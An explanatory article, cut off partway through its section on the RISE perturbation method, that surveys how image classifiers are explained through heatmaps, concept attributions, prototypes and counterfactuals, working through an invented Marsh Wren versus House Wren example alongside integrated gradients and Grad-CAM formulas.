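# Forms of explanation for image classifiers: heatmaps, concepts, prototypes and counterfactuals

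## Image classifiers and what it means to explain one

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and picks a label for it from a fixed list, such as the bird species of a country. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose settings come from training on labelled photographs rather than from rules written by a programmer. The classifier outputs a label and a number, but no reason. An explanation is an attempt to supply the reason. It can be a heatmap laid over the photo, a list of attributes such as "white eyebrow", a set of known cases that the photo resembles, or an altered photo that would get a different label. Judging any of these explanations takes some knowledge of how the classifier computes its label.

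### From pixels to scores

The network receives a colour photo as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The lecture slides for Stanford's computer vision course CS231n (2025) use the example of a 32 × 32 pixel image, which contains 3,072 numbers. A function turns these into 10 classifier scores, or logits, one per class. The function contains many numbers called weights, which training gradually adjusts until photos of a given class tend to produce a high score for that class.

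Modern networks do this in two stages. In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) write the prediction as ŷ = g(f(x)), where x is the image. The backbone, f, turns the image into a feature vector, a list of numbers that represents an image, or a patch of it, at an inner layer of the network. The head, g, then turns the feature vector into class scores.

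The older kind of backbone is the convolutional network. Its basic part is a filter, a small grid of weights that slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products, so the result is large where the image resembles the filter's pattern. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) described the ResNets, a widely used family of these networks. In the 50-layer version, the first layer applies 64 filters of 7 × 7 pixels each to a photo of 224 × 224 pixels. Later layers apply more filters to the results of earlier ones, on increasingly coarse grids, and the last of these layers produces a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. Each of the 49 positions therefore has its own feature vector, which roughly describes the part of the photo around it.

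The network then averages the 49 vectors into one. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed this step, called global average pooling, in part because it makes the result less sensitive to the object's position in the image. The step also makes the result harder to explain, because the final vector no longer records where anything was.

The newer kind of backbone is the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, built by treating pieces of an image as a language model treats words. It works in this order:

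1. Cut the photo into square patches of 16 × 16 pixels. A photo of 224 × 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 of them.
2. Multiply the pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix, which gives one vector per patch, and add numbers that encode the patch's position.
3. Put one extra vector, the classification token, at the front of the sequence. It corresponds to no part of the photo.
4. Pass the whole sequence through a stack of layers (12 in the smallest model, 32 in the largest). In each layer an operation called self-attention updates every vector with a weighted mixture of all the vectors in the sequence.
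5. Take the final state of the classification token as the feature vector of the whole photo, and compute the class scores from it.

In a convolutional network, information spreads outward from each position a little at each layer, whereas in a vision transformer any patch can affect any other from the first layer on. A patch's vector deep in the transformer may therefore carry information about the far corner of the photo, so reading it as a description of that patch alone may be a mistake.

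The last step is the plainest part of both designs. In a ResNet, and in a vision transformer after its final round of training, the head is a single linear layer. If z is the feature vector, the score of class k is

s_k = w_k · z + b_k

where w_k holds one weight for each number in z, and b_k is a constant. The network multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the products. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

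p_k = e^(s_k) / Σ_j e^(s_j)

### A wren among reeds

In an invented example, a bird classifier correctly labels a photo of a small brown bird among reeds as Marsh Wren. It gives Marsh Wren a score of 2.0 and House Wren, the next-highest class, a score of 1.0.

The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a named rival, here 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0. If the classifier knows only these two species, the margin fixes the probability, because softmax reduces to

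p(Marsh Wren) = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73

A margin of zero would give a probability of 0.5, and a margin of 3.0 about 0.95. With more than two classes, the margin no longer determines the probability. Suppose the list also includes Sedge Wren, with a score of 1.0. The probability of Marsh Wren drops to about 0.58, although its margin over House Wren is still 1.0. The margin is the better number to explain when the question is "why this species and not that one?", because a third species does not affect it.

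A birdwatcher would answer that question by pointing at the bird's face. The Marsh Wren has a white eyebrow, a pale stripe above the eye. The House Wren has at most an indistinct one, according to All About Birds' *House Wren Similar Species Comparison*. This example uses only the eyebrow to tell the two species apart, but real Marsh Wrens also have black-and-white streaks down their backs, which House Wrens lack, according to All About Birds' *Marsh Wren Similar Species Comparison*.

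The two species also differ in habitat. Marsh Wrens live in cattail marshes and rushes, while House Wrens live in scrub and around buildings. eBird's *Marsh Wren* page describes habitat as "a good clue" for human observers. A training set of wren photos will probably show the same pattern, with reeds behind most of the Marsh Wrens and few of the House Wrens. A classifier could reach a score of 2.0 using the eyebrow, the back, the reeds or some mixture, and the 0.73 would be the same in every case.

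### Why the weights do not settle it

Anyone with the model can print every weight and every intermediate number for the wren photo. With a ResNet, they can also easily list the 2,048 products that add up to the Marsh Wren score and find the largest. But the features aren't labeled. Suppose the largest product comes from feature 1,311. To learn whether that feature responds to eyebrows or to vertical stems, they have to go back a layer, where the numbers aren't labeled either, and so on down to the pixels.

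Kaiming He and colleagues count 3.8 billion multiply-and-add operations for one pass of the 50-layer network. According to *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, a human has no chance of following the exact mapping from input to prediction, because millions of weights interact. These interactions are as much of an obstacle as the number of operations. Steps between the layers set negative numbers to zero, so a weight that matters a great deal for one photo may have no effect on the next, and no weight has a fixed meaning that a person could look up.

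Image classifiers have become harder to explain as they have grown. In *Explainability for Vision Foundation Models*, Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues (2025) trace this growth from LeNet, a 1998 network with 60,000 weights, to a 2016 ResNet with 42.7 million. The vision transformers that Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained have between 86 million and 632 million.

A full printout of the classifier's calculations would be a complete and exact account of why the photo got its label, but it would be useless to a birdwatcher. Any explanation short enough to read has to leave out nearly all of those calculations, so there is always a risk that it misrepresents how the classifier chose the label.

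### Scope and timing

A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why the classifier labeled this photo Marsh Wren. A global explanation covers a class or the whole model, such as what the classifier generally relies on when it predicts Marsh Wren. (Wan and colleagues reserve "global" for the whole model and use "semi-local" for a single class, but here "global" covers both for convenience.) Neither kind of explanation follows from the other. For example, the reeds might account for most Marsh Wren predictions while the eyebrow accounts for this one, perhaps because the reeds are out of focus.

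Explanations also differ in whether they are added after training or built into the model. A post-hoc explanation is computed for a model that was trained without regard to it. For example, a separate procedure probes the trained bird classifier or reads its inner values. A model is interpretable by design if it computes its prediction through the same parts that it shows as its explanation. *Methods Overview* gives the simple example of a classifier that finds the k most similar known images and returns their most common label. Showing those k images fully explains the prediction because nothing else went into the vote.

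That holds for the vote, but it may not hold for how the program decides which images count as similar. If a deep network makes that decision, that step is still hard to interpret. Kazmierczak and colleagues similarly describe the by-design models now common in computer vision as containing interpretable components without being transparent throughout. Even simple models can blur the line between by-design and post-hoc explanation. Logistic regression is a standard example of an interpretable model, but most people can read its coefficients only after further calculation, which is itself a kind of post-hoc work. Researchers disagree about whether post-hoc explanations deserve trust when the stakes are high, but the terms "by-design" and "post-hoc" describe only how an explanation is produced, not whether it is true.

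### Faithful and plausible

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept confusing the two. They were writing about language software, but the distinction also applies unchanged to images. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses their definitions of both terms.

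If the wren classifier learned to rely on the reeds, replacing them with a lawn might lower the margin from 1.0 to −0.5 and flip the label to House Wren, while painting over the eyebrow would leave the margin at 1.0 (these numbers are also invented). A post-hoc method might still produce a heatmap that highlights the bird's head. A birdwatcher would find this heatmap entirely plausible because she would look at the head herself, but it would be wrong about the model. It would lead her to trust the classifier on a Marsh Wren perched on a garden fence, where the classifier is likely to fail.

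Image classifiers' reliance on backgrounds is well documented. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) studied CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, by averaging its predictions over images with the same background. Railway tracks strongly pushed CLIP towards the answers "locomotive" and "bullet train", even when the photo showed a different object. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) removed image patches one at a time and found that, for certain classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos, predictions for many images depended heavily on things other than the object, such as watermarks. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, still treat reliance on backgrounds as a problem that needs fixing.

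*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) gives the clearest demonstration of a misleading map. The researchers built a convolutional network that could not use the bottom 24% of the image, by fixing at zero the weights that would have connected that strip to the class scores. The network still put the right class among its top five for 87.0% of ImageNet test photos, compared with 90.4% without the block. They then made composite photos with one animal in the usable part of the image and another of the same kind in the blocked strip. Grad-CAM, one of the most popular heatmap methods, highlighted the animal in the blocked strip, even though it could not have affected the scores. On the first set of 100 composites, the strip accounted for an average of 22.7% of the map's strength, measured as a ratio of norms. One of the eight methods they tried, HiResCAM,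 did not highlight the strip, but it also failed to highlight much of the image that the network could use.

This unusual network was built to expose the fault, so the result proves that such maps can mislead but gives little evidence of how often they do. Heatmaps can also correctly highlight the background. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) trained a model on photos in which every bird stood against sky and every dog against bamboo. The maps matched the background closely, with similarity scores from 0.78 to 0.98.

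Jacovi and Goldberg argue against judging explanations by asking people which one looks right, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also don't accept usefulness as proof that an explanation matches the model. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that claims that a model is interpretable by design need the same checking.

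They also propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Every short explanation loses information, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input on which it fails, and calling it "unfaithful" on those grounds is not very informative. A more useful finding would be that a heatmap method is reliable for wrens on bare branches but not for wrens in reeds.

### What people want explanations for

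*Goals of Interpretability*, another chapter of the same textbook, groups the reasons for wanting an explanation into three kinds. The first is to debug the model. An explanation can reveal, for example, that a model distinguishes wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, a flaw that high accuracy can hide. The second is to check a single decision, as when a birdwatcher wants grounds for accepting a Marsh Wren record or a loan applicant wants grounds for contesting a rejection. The third is to learn from the model. Scientists have used a model that predicts almond yields to study how fertilizer affects the crop, and an ornithologist might hope that a bird classifier has picked up a difference in plumage that the field guides miss.

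## The question each form of explanation answers

A birdwatcher who wants to check the Marsh Wren record could ask four questions about the prediction, and each form of explanation answers one. A heatmap shows where in the photo the evidence was. It is an image-sized map that gives each pixel or region a number for its importance to an output. Concepts show which attributes counted. A concept is an attribute people can name, such as "white eyebrow", tied to a unit or a direction in the network's feature space. Prototypes are stored examples or image parts to compare with the new photo, and they show which known cases it resembles. A counterfactual is an altered version of the photo, as close to the original as possible, that gets a different prediction, so it shows what would have to differ for another answer.

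*xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for computer vision, gives much the same questions for heatmaps, concepts and prototypes. Shukla's doctoral thesis, *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), frames the question for counterfactuals as a search for the smallest change to the input that would change the prediction.

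Suppose the wren classifier relies mostly on the eyebrow and a little on the reeds. The four answers, all about the margin of 1.0 over House Wren, might then look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Form | Question | Answer for the wren photo | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Where was the evidence? | A bright patch above the eye, a faint glow on the reeds | Whether the colour, the shape or the contrast of the patch mattered |
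| Concepts | Which attributes counted? | "White eyebrow" adds 0.7 and "reeds" adds 0.3 | Where the eyebrow is, and whether the network's "white eyebrow" is the same as a birdwatcher's |
| Prototypes | Which known cases does this resemble? | Two stored photos of Marsh Wrens | In what respect the photos are alike |
| Counterfactual | What would have to differ for another answer? | With a brown eyebrow the label is House Wren, at a margin of −0.2 | Which other changes would also have flipped the label |

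Nguyen and colleagues point out that a heatmap does not show whether the model has learned "bird beak" or only "bright area". It is also hard to work out one form of explanation's answer from another's. The photo edited to remove the eyebrow gets a margin of −0.2, because the brown feathers now above the eye are evidence for House Wren. Someone who had read only that the eyebrow adds 0.7 might have expected 0.3.

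### The questions users ask

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) compiled a longer list of questions about explainable AI (XAI), the XAI Question Bank. They started with existing explanation methods and worked out which questions each could answer. In their table, heatmaps answer "Why?". Similar examples with the same label answer "Why?" and "How to still be this?", which asks how much could change without affecting the prediction. Counterfactual examples answer "Why?", "Why not?" and "How to be that?". The table has no separate row for concepts.

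They then interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM, who supplied 170 questions that users might ask. The bank's categories covered 124 of these. The researchers set aside 22 of the other 46 as too specific to one product and condensed the rest into five new forms of question. Some of the bank's categories concern the training data and the system's overall performance. For example, a birdwatcher might want to know how often the classifier identifies wrens correctly. Answering her requires an accuracy figure, which none of the four forms of explanation provides.

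The interviews are limited evidence of what users want, because designers at one company were speaking for their users. The interviewers also put "Why" and "Why not" on a single card to save time, so the study can't show how often people want each. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) tested the question bank with users and found recurring needs it didn't cover. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) turned the idea into a design procedure in which a team collects users' questions before choosing a technique.

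### Why this class rather than that one

"Why Marsh Wren?" is an ambiguous question. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel illustrated this kind of ambiguity with the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly told a journalist that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. The journalist presumably wanted to know why Sutton robbed anything at all, but his reply explains why he robbed banks rather than other places.

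A contrastive explanation accounts for one outcome relative to another. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, calls the outcome that occurred the fact and the imagined alternative the foil. He cites his own review of more than 250 papers in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, which concluded that people ask why one thing happened rather than another even when they don't state the alternative. To define a good answer, he uses the philosopher Peter Lipton's Difference Condition. Under this condition, an answer to "why P rather than Q?" must name something that helped to cause P and that has no counterpart among the events leading up to Q's failure to occur.

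Miller applies this to a program that has correctly labelled a crow. If someone asks why the bird is a crow and not a magpie, pointing to its beak, feathers, wings and feet would be a poor answer, because magpies have all of those. A good answer would be that magpies have white plumage.

The philosopher Temple argued that contrastive questions are not special, because "Why P rather than Q?" is just the ordinary question "Why P and not Q?". Lipton replied that answering the ordinary question requires a full account of both P and not-Q, far more than the person wanted. His reply matters for heatmaps, because a common way to compare two classes is to show a complete map for each and leave the viewer to find the difference.

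The difference is easy to compute from the scores. Suppose that a heatmap method divides each score among three regions so that the parts add up to the total (these numbers are also invented):

| Region | Marsh Wren score | House Wren score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body and tail | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Eyebrow | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| Reeds | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A heatmap of the Marsh Wren score would be brightest on the body, which contributes 65% of the score. A heatmap of the margin would leave the body dark and put 70% of the weight on the eyebrow. Both maps would be correct, but only the margin map meets Lipton's condition. A birdwatcher who took the Marsh Wren map as an answer to "why not House Wren?" would wrongly conclude that the classifier did not use the eyebrow.

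The same confusion can arise when software explains the probability instead of the score. With two classes, the gradient (the rate at which an output changes as the pixels change) obeys

∇p(Marsh Wren) = p(1 − p) · ∇(s_Marsh − s_House)

For the wren photo, p(1 − p) is about 0.73 × 0.27 ≈ 0.20, the same for every pixel. A gradient map of the probability therefore has the same pattern as a gradient map of the margin, with values about one-fifth as large. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in their reproducibility review of *"Why Not Other Classes?"*, endorse the general version of this result, that explaining the probability gives a weighted contrast with the other classes. Two people could run the same heatmap method on the same photo and get different pictures because one chose the score and the other the probability.

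When a classifier has many classes, someone has to choose the foil. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) offers several options, including the mean of all the other classes' scores and a smoothed maximum that gives the strongest rival the most weight. For a classifier that covers hundreds of species, the mean would come largely from the scores for ducks, gulls and hawks, so the small brown body would count as evidence again. The smoothed maximum is closer to what a birdwatcher means by the question.

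Concept explanations, like heatmaps, can be contrastive. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) computes how much each concept contributes to the margin between a target class and a foil. A concept with a positive value favours the target, and one with a negative value favours the foil.

A contrastive explanation also differs from a counterfactual. The original work that Eriksson and colleagues checked compared its method with few other contrastive methods. Its authors defended this by saying that many of those methods show how to change an image into another class, while theirs explains why the image as it stands belongs to one class and not the others. Miller distinguishes another question, which is why one photo was labelled Marsh Wren when another was labelled House Wren. Both outcomes happened, so the answer has to compare the two photos, and a margin map of one of them is not enough.

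### Two axes for heatmaps

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, argue that people misread heatmaps because the maps don't come with their questions attached. They classify the questions along two axes. The reference frame is either pointwise (why this?) or contrastive (why this and not that?). The granularity is either a single class or a group of related classes. Applied to wrens, their scheme pairs each question with a different number to explain:

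- "Why Marsh Wren?" takes the Marsh Wren score.
- "Why Marsh Wren and not House Wren?" takes the margin.
- "Why a wren?" takes the sum of the scores of all the wren classes.
- "Why a wren and not a sparrow?" takes the wren sum minus the sparrow sum.
- "Why Marsh Wren and not some other wren?" takes the Marsh Wren score minus the sum of the other wrens' scores.

If the scores are logits, the last recipe can mark a neutral feature as evidence against a class. Suppose the body adds 1.3 to the score of Marsh Wren and to the score of each of four other wrens. The body's share of the difference is then 1.3 − (4 × 1.3) = −3.9, so the map would mark it as strong evidence against Marsh Wren, even though it is neutral among wrens. Subtracting the mean of the other four scores instead, as in *DiffGradCAM*, would bring the body's share to zero.

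Elisha and colleagues tested ten heatmap methods, adapted to these questions, on four networks and three sets of photos. They blacked out between 10% and 90% of the pixels, starting with the ones the map ranked highest, and tracked the class probabilities. On the two-class contrast, Iterated Integrated Attributions came first for every network and dataset. On ImageNet photos with a 50-layer ResNet, for example, it scored 25.1 against 22.6 for a contrastive Grad-CAM. Three of the paper's four authors helped invent the winning method, so an independent repeat would be useful.

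They also conclude that explanations of groups are easier to get right than explanations of single classes, because the group scores were higher. This seems weakly supported, since each question has its own scoring formula and the scores are not on a common scale. The two axes are useful regardless of the test results, because they prompt a viewer to ask which class or group a heatmap is about and what it is being compared with.

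### How surveys divide the field

Researchers have not agreed on a list of forms. Three recent overviews of explanation in computer vision sort the same material quite differently.

| | Nguyen and colleagues | Wan and colleagues | Shukla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | A family | Under "attention" | A family, "attribution" |
| Concepts | A family, but only as concept bottleneck models | Under "semantic unit" | A family |
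| Prototypes | A family | Under "exemplar" | Under concepts |
| Counterfactuals | No family | A methodology; the images are under "exemplar" | A family |
| Written explanations | No family | Under "semantic unit" | A family |

Much of the disagreement comes from sorting explanations by different properties. Nguyen and colleagues follow established lines of research, so one of their families is an architecture, the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a list of concepts and then predicts the class from that list. They add a fourth family of hybrids, which doesn't answer a separate question. Wan and colleagues sort explanations by how they look, and separately by their purpose, their object and how researchers derive them. One method can belong to several of their categories. Shukla's thesis is about counterfactuals, so it gives them their own family.

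Schwalbe and Finzel (2023), in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*, found the same pattern on a larger scale, across more than 50 surveys whose schemes often differed in focus but overlapped in many places. They also complained that some taxonomies are little more than chapter outlines.

All three overviews separate marking a region from naming an attribute, and all three recognise, at least in passing, the difference between post-hoc and by-design explanations. Prototypes are less clearly a separate form. Shukla files ProtoPNet, a network that compares patches of a photo with learned prototypes, under concepts. But a matching patch from another wren photo doesn't name an attribute, so the viewer still has to guess whether the match rests on the eyebrow, the bill or the lighting. One overview has no family for counterfactuals, but there is good reason to keep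 them separate because no other form answers their question.

### Hard cases

Sorting explanations by the question they answer helps classify those that look like one form but behave like another. It also helps to ask whether an explanation's content is tied to anything the model computed.

A heatmap can show where a network detects a concept, such as "reeds". Shukla draws such maps with CAVLI, which hides random sets of patches in a photo and gives each patch one weight for its effect on the class prediction and another for its link to the concept. CAVLI then correlates the two sets of weights and multiplies the result by the network's sensitivity to the concept to get a dependency score. The map alone is still a heatmap, with a concept as its target instead of a class. It can't show that the concept affected the prediction, because a network could detect reeds without using them to predict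 the class. Together, the map and the dependency score form a concept explanation.

CAVLI's score also needs checking, because CAVLI and TCAV, an older concept test, can rank concepts differently. For zebra photos in the GoogLeNet network, CAVLI gave "grassland" a higher average score than "stripes" (0.26 against 0.17), while TCAV scored "stripes" higher (0.78 against 0.62).

A prototype with a text label is still a prototype if the model computes its prediction from the similarity to the stored image part. Wan and colleagues mention one such system, SPANet, as a bridge between examples and concepts. If swapping the label "white eyebrow" for "long bill" would not change the prediction, the label is a caption, and somebody has to verify it separately. The explanation would belong with concepts if the model used the named attribute itself to compute the class.

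The nearest training image is the training photo whose feature vector is closest to that of the new photo. It also belongs with prototypes, because it answers the question about known cases. With an ordinary classifier, however, the comparison is made after the prediction and plays no part in it. The nearest photo with a different label, such as the most similar House Wren, is harder to classify. Liao and colleagues would count it as a counterfactual example. By the stricter definition it isn't one, because it is a photo of a different bird, not an altered version of the input. It fits Miller's question about two real photos better.

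Researchers can also use feature visualisation, which generates a synthetic image that activates one unit of the network as strongly as possible. The image offers a clue to what a unit, such as the unlabelled feature 1,311, responds to in general, but it does not show how much that unit mattered to this prediction. It is also neither a known case nor an edit of the wren photo, so it belongs to none of the four forms, although Wan and colleagues place generated images among the exemplars. It can still help someone name a unit for use in a concept explanation.

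Written rationales are the easiest explanations to put in the wrong category. "This is a Marsh Wren because it has a white eyebrow" reads like a list of concepts, but it counts as one only if the words report attributes tied to the network's internal values. Wan and colleagues describe systems that write such sentences by combining evidence from the image with a description of the class. Such a sentence could be true of Marsh Wrens without describing how the classifier reached its decision. Shukla cites empirical work in which many textual justifications did not reflect the model's actual decision process. Language can express any of the four answers ("it resembles these photos", "with a brown eyebrow it would be a House Wren"), so it makes more sense to treat it as a medium than as a fifth form.

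A circuit diagram answers a different question altogether: through which parts of the network did the evidence travel? Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, represent a vision transformer as a graph of components and define a circuit as a subset of the connections between them. To test a candidate, they run the network on a normal photo and on a copy from which software has erased the object and filled the gap with background. Connections inside the circuit carry values from the normal photo, and all others carry values from the erased copy. The circuit is faithful if

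M(E) − M(E_C) ≤ ε

where M measures performance on the task, E is the full set of connections, E_C is the circuit and ε is a small tolerance. This is an unusually explicit standard of faithfulness, and the researchers report circuits up to ten times sparser than those of earlier methods. But the components in the diagram have no names. A birdwatcher could hold a faithful circuit for Marsh Wren and still not know whether it carried the eyebrow or the reeds.

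## How heatmaps are computed

Heatmap methods differ in how they compute the value of each pixel. Some differentiate an output, such as the margin of Marsh Wren over House Wren, with respect to the pixels. Others weight the grids of values at an inner layer, and others hide parts of the photo and run the classifier again. A bright pixel means something different in each method, even though the heatmaps look similar.

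### Gradient maps

The simplest heatmap is the gradient map, which Nguyen and colleagues trace to work by Karen Simonyan and colleagues. If s is the output and x_i is the value of pixel i, the brightness of the pixel is

M_i = |∂s / ∂x_i|

One backward pass through the network, the same calculation used in training, gives the derivative of the output with respect to every pixel. A pixel is bright if a slight change in its value would change the output a lot. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) describes the method as a linear approximation of the network around the photo. Raw gradient maps tend to be noisy, so a variant called SmoothGrad adds a little noise to several copies of the photo and averages their maps.

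Averaging does not fix a more basic fault. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient map gives the input no importance, even though the output rose by 1 between x = 0 and x = 2. Similarly, a wren classifier's score could stop rising once the stripe above the eye is pale enough. A very white stripe would then have a gradient near zero, and the map would be dark there even though the stripe is the strongest evidence for a wren.

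### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and his colleagues' remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a path to the photo x from a baseline image x′, which stands for the absence of evidence. The baseline is usually a black image, so the path is a series of copies of the photo that brighten steadily from black. The value of pixel i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

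where F is the output and α is the fraction of the path covered. In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the network receives 2α. Its gradient is 1 until α = 0.5 and 0 after that, so the integral is 0.5 and

IG = (2 − 0) × 0.5 = 1

which is exactly how much the output rose. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points. Five points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0) give 0.8 in this example, and 25 points give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 points are usually enough to come within 5%.

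The match between the attribution and the rise in output is no accident. Integrated gradients have a property called completeness:

Σ_i IG_i = F(x) − F(x′)

As *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains, completeness makes each pixel's value a share of the change in output. A value of 0.01 on a map of the wren margin means that the pixel contributed 0.01 to the difference between the margin for the photo and the margin for the baseline. A negative value means that the pixel lowered the margin. For example, in a network that graded eye disease from photos of the retina, the edges of lesions got positive values and their interiors got negative ones. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that the network focused on the boundaries. Completeness also provides a check on the software. If the values' total clearly differs from the change in output, the path needs more points.

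The method is also linear, so the map of the margin is the Marsh Wren map minus the House Wren map, provided both are computed for the raw scores with the same baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues chose their method, integrated gradients, for its mathematical properties because they could not find an empirical test that separated the faults of a heatmap method from those of the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, accepts that several sets of axioms single out integrated gradients. But it points out that each proof fixes the path and the class of permitted methods in advance, so the result still depends on those assumptions.

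### The baseline problem

The proofs also don't specify a baseline, so the user must choose one. The factor (x_i − x′_i) in the formula means that a pixel with the same value as the baseline always gets zero. With a black baseline, pure black streaks on the Marsh Wren's back would get no credit, however heavily the classifier relied on them. With a white baseline, the streaks could get credit but a pure white eyebrow would get zero, and both maps would satisfy completeness.

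Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image for object recognition. They say random noise also qualifies but may give less clean edges. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, showed that each baseline implies its own assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing, and that the choice can significantly alter the interpretation. The baseline's score also affects the total attribution divided among the pixels. If the black image already had a margin of 0.4 in favour of Marsh Wren (an invented figure), the total for the wren photo would be only 0.6.

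Expected Gradients, which Erion and colleagues proposed in 2021, avoids relying on a single baseline by averaging over many drawn from the training photos. According to *local path integration for attribution* (2023), this often exaggerates the importance of irrelevant background. That would make it harder to tell whether a wren classifier relies on reeds.

### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

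Class activation mapping (CAM) recovers the locations that a ResNet loses when it averages its feature vectors. It does so by changing the order of the sums. Each filter, or channel, in the last convolutional layer produces a grid of values called a feature map. If A^k is the feature map of channel k, w_k is that channel's weight in the class score and Z is the number of grid positions, then, leaving out the constant,

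s = Σ_k w_k · (1/Z) Σ_ij A^k_ij = (1/Z) Σ_ij (Σ_k w_k A^k_ij)

The bracket on the right holds one number for each position, and the grid of these numbers is the heatmap. The score is the average of these numbers.

This only works if nothing but pooling and one linear layer follows the last convolution. VGG-16, an older network, has extra layers there. According to Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, a version of it rebuilt and retrained for CAM had an error rate of 33.4%, against 30.4% for the original. Their own method avoids retraining by estimating the weights from gradients:

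1. Run the photo through the network and keep the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every value in those maps.
3. Average the gradients over all positions in each channel to get one weight per channel, α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂s/∂A^k_ij.
4. Add up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and replace negative totals with zero: L = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k).
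5. Enlarge the result to the size of the photo.

Here is the calculation for an invented 2 × 2 grid with two channels, whose weights are 0.6 and 0.3:

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | 0.6 × channel 1 + 0.3 × channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

The top right is as bright as the top left because channel 2 responds twice as strongly there, which makes up for its smaller weight. The cut at zero changes nothing here. If channel 2 had a weight of −0.3, the top right would come to −0.6 and the bottom left to −0.3, and the cut would make both dark. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative totals to zero because those regions probably belong to other classes, and because maps without the cut located objects less well. As a result, a Grad-CAM map of the Marsh Wren score can't show evidence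 against Marsh Wren.

A region is bright on a Grad-CAM map if it strongly activates channels that, averaged over the whole grid, raise the score. This averaging can highlight regions that have no effect on the score. Suppose a channel's gradients are 1.2 at the two top positions and 0 at the two bottom ones. The channel's weight is then 0.6 everywhere, so anything that activates it in the bottom row lights up. This is why Grad-CAM highlighted animals in the strip of the image that Taimeskhanov and colleagues had disconnected. HiResCAM, which left the strip dark, skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient, as *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes. In a network such as ResNet-50, where only average pooling and a linear layer follow the feature maps, a channel's gradient is the same at every position, so averaging doesn't change it.

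Grad-CAM maps are coarse because they have only as many cells as the layer they come from. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has a 14 × 14 grid, and ResNet-50's has 7 × 7, so each ResNet cell covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels in a 224-pixel photo. The wren's eyebrow, eye and bill could all fall into one cell. Enlarging the map smooths its edges but adds no detail. Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from them were much worse at distinguishing classes. Layer-CAM addresses this trade-off by combining maps from several depths. Selvaraju and colleagues instead multiplied the coarse map by a fine-grained gradient map, which brought out details such as a cat's stripes. That gradient map looks nearly the same for every class, so the extra detail is weak evidence about any one class.

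### Hiding parts of the photo

Perturbation methods need no gradients or feature maps. They can explain a classifier that runs on someone else's server, because they use only its outputs. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed one of the simplest:

1. Draw a 7 × 7 grid and switch each cell on or off at random, with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the photo, blending the edges between cells, and crop it at a random offset. The result is a mask with values from 0 to 1.
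3. Multiply the photo by the mask, which darkens the hidden parts, and record the classifier's score for the class.
4. Repeat this several thousand times.
5. Average the masks, weighting each by its score, and divide by the average mask value.

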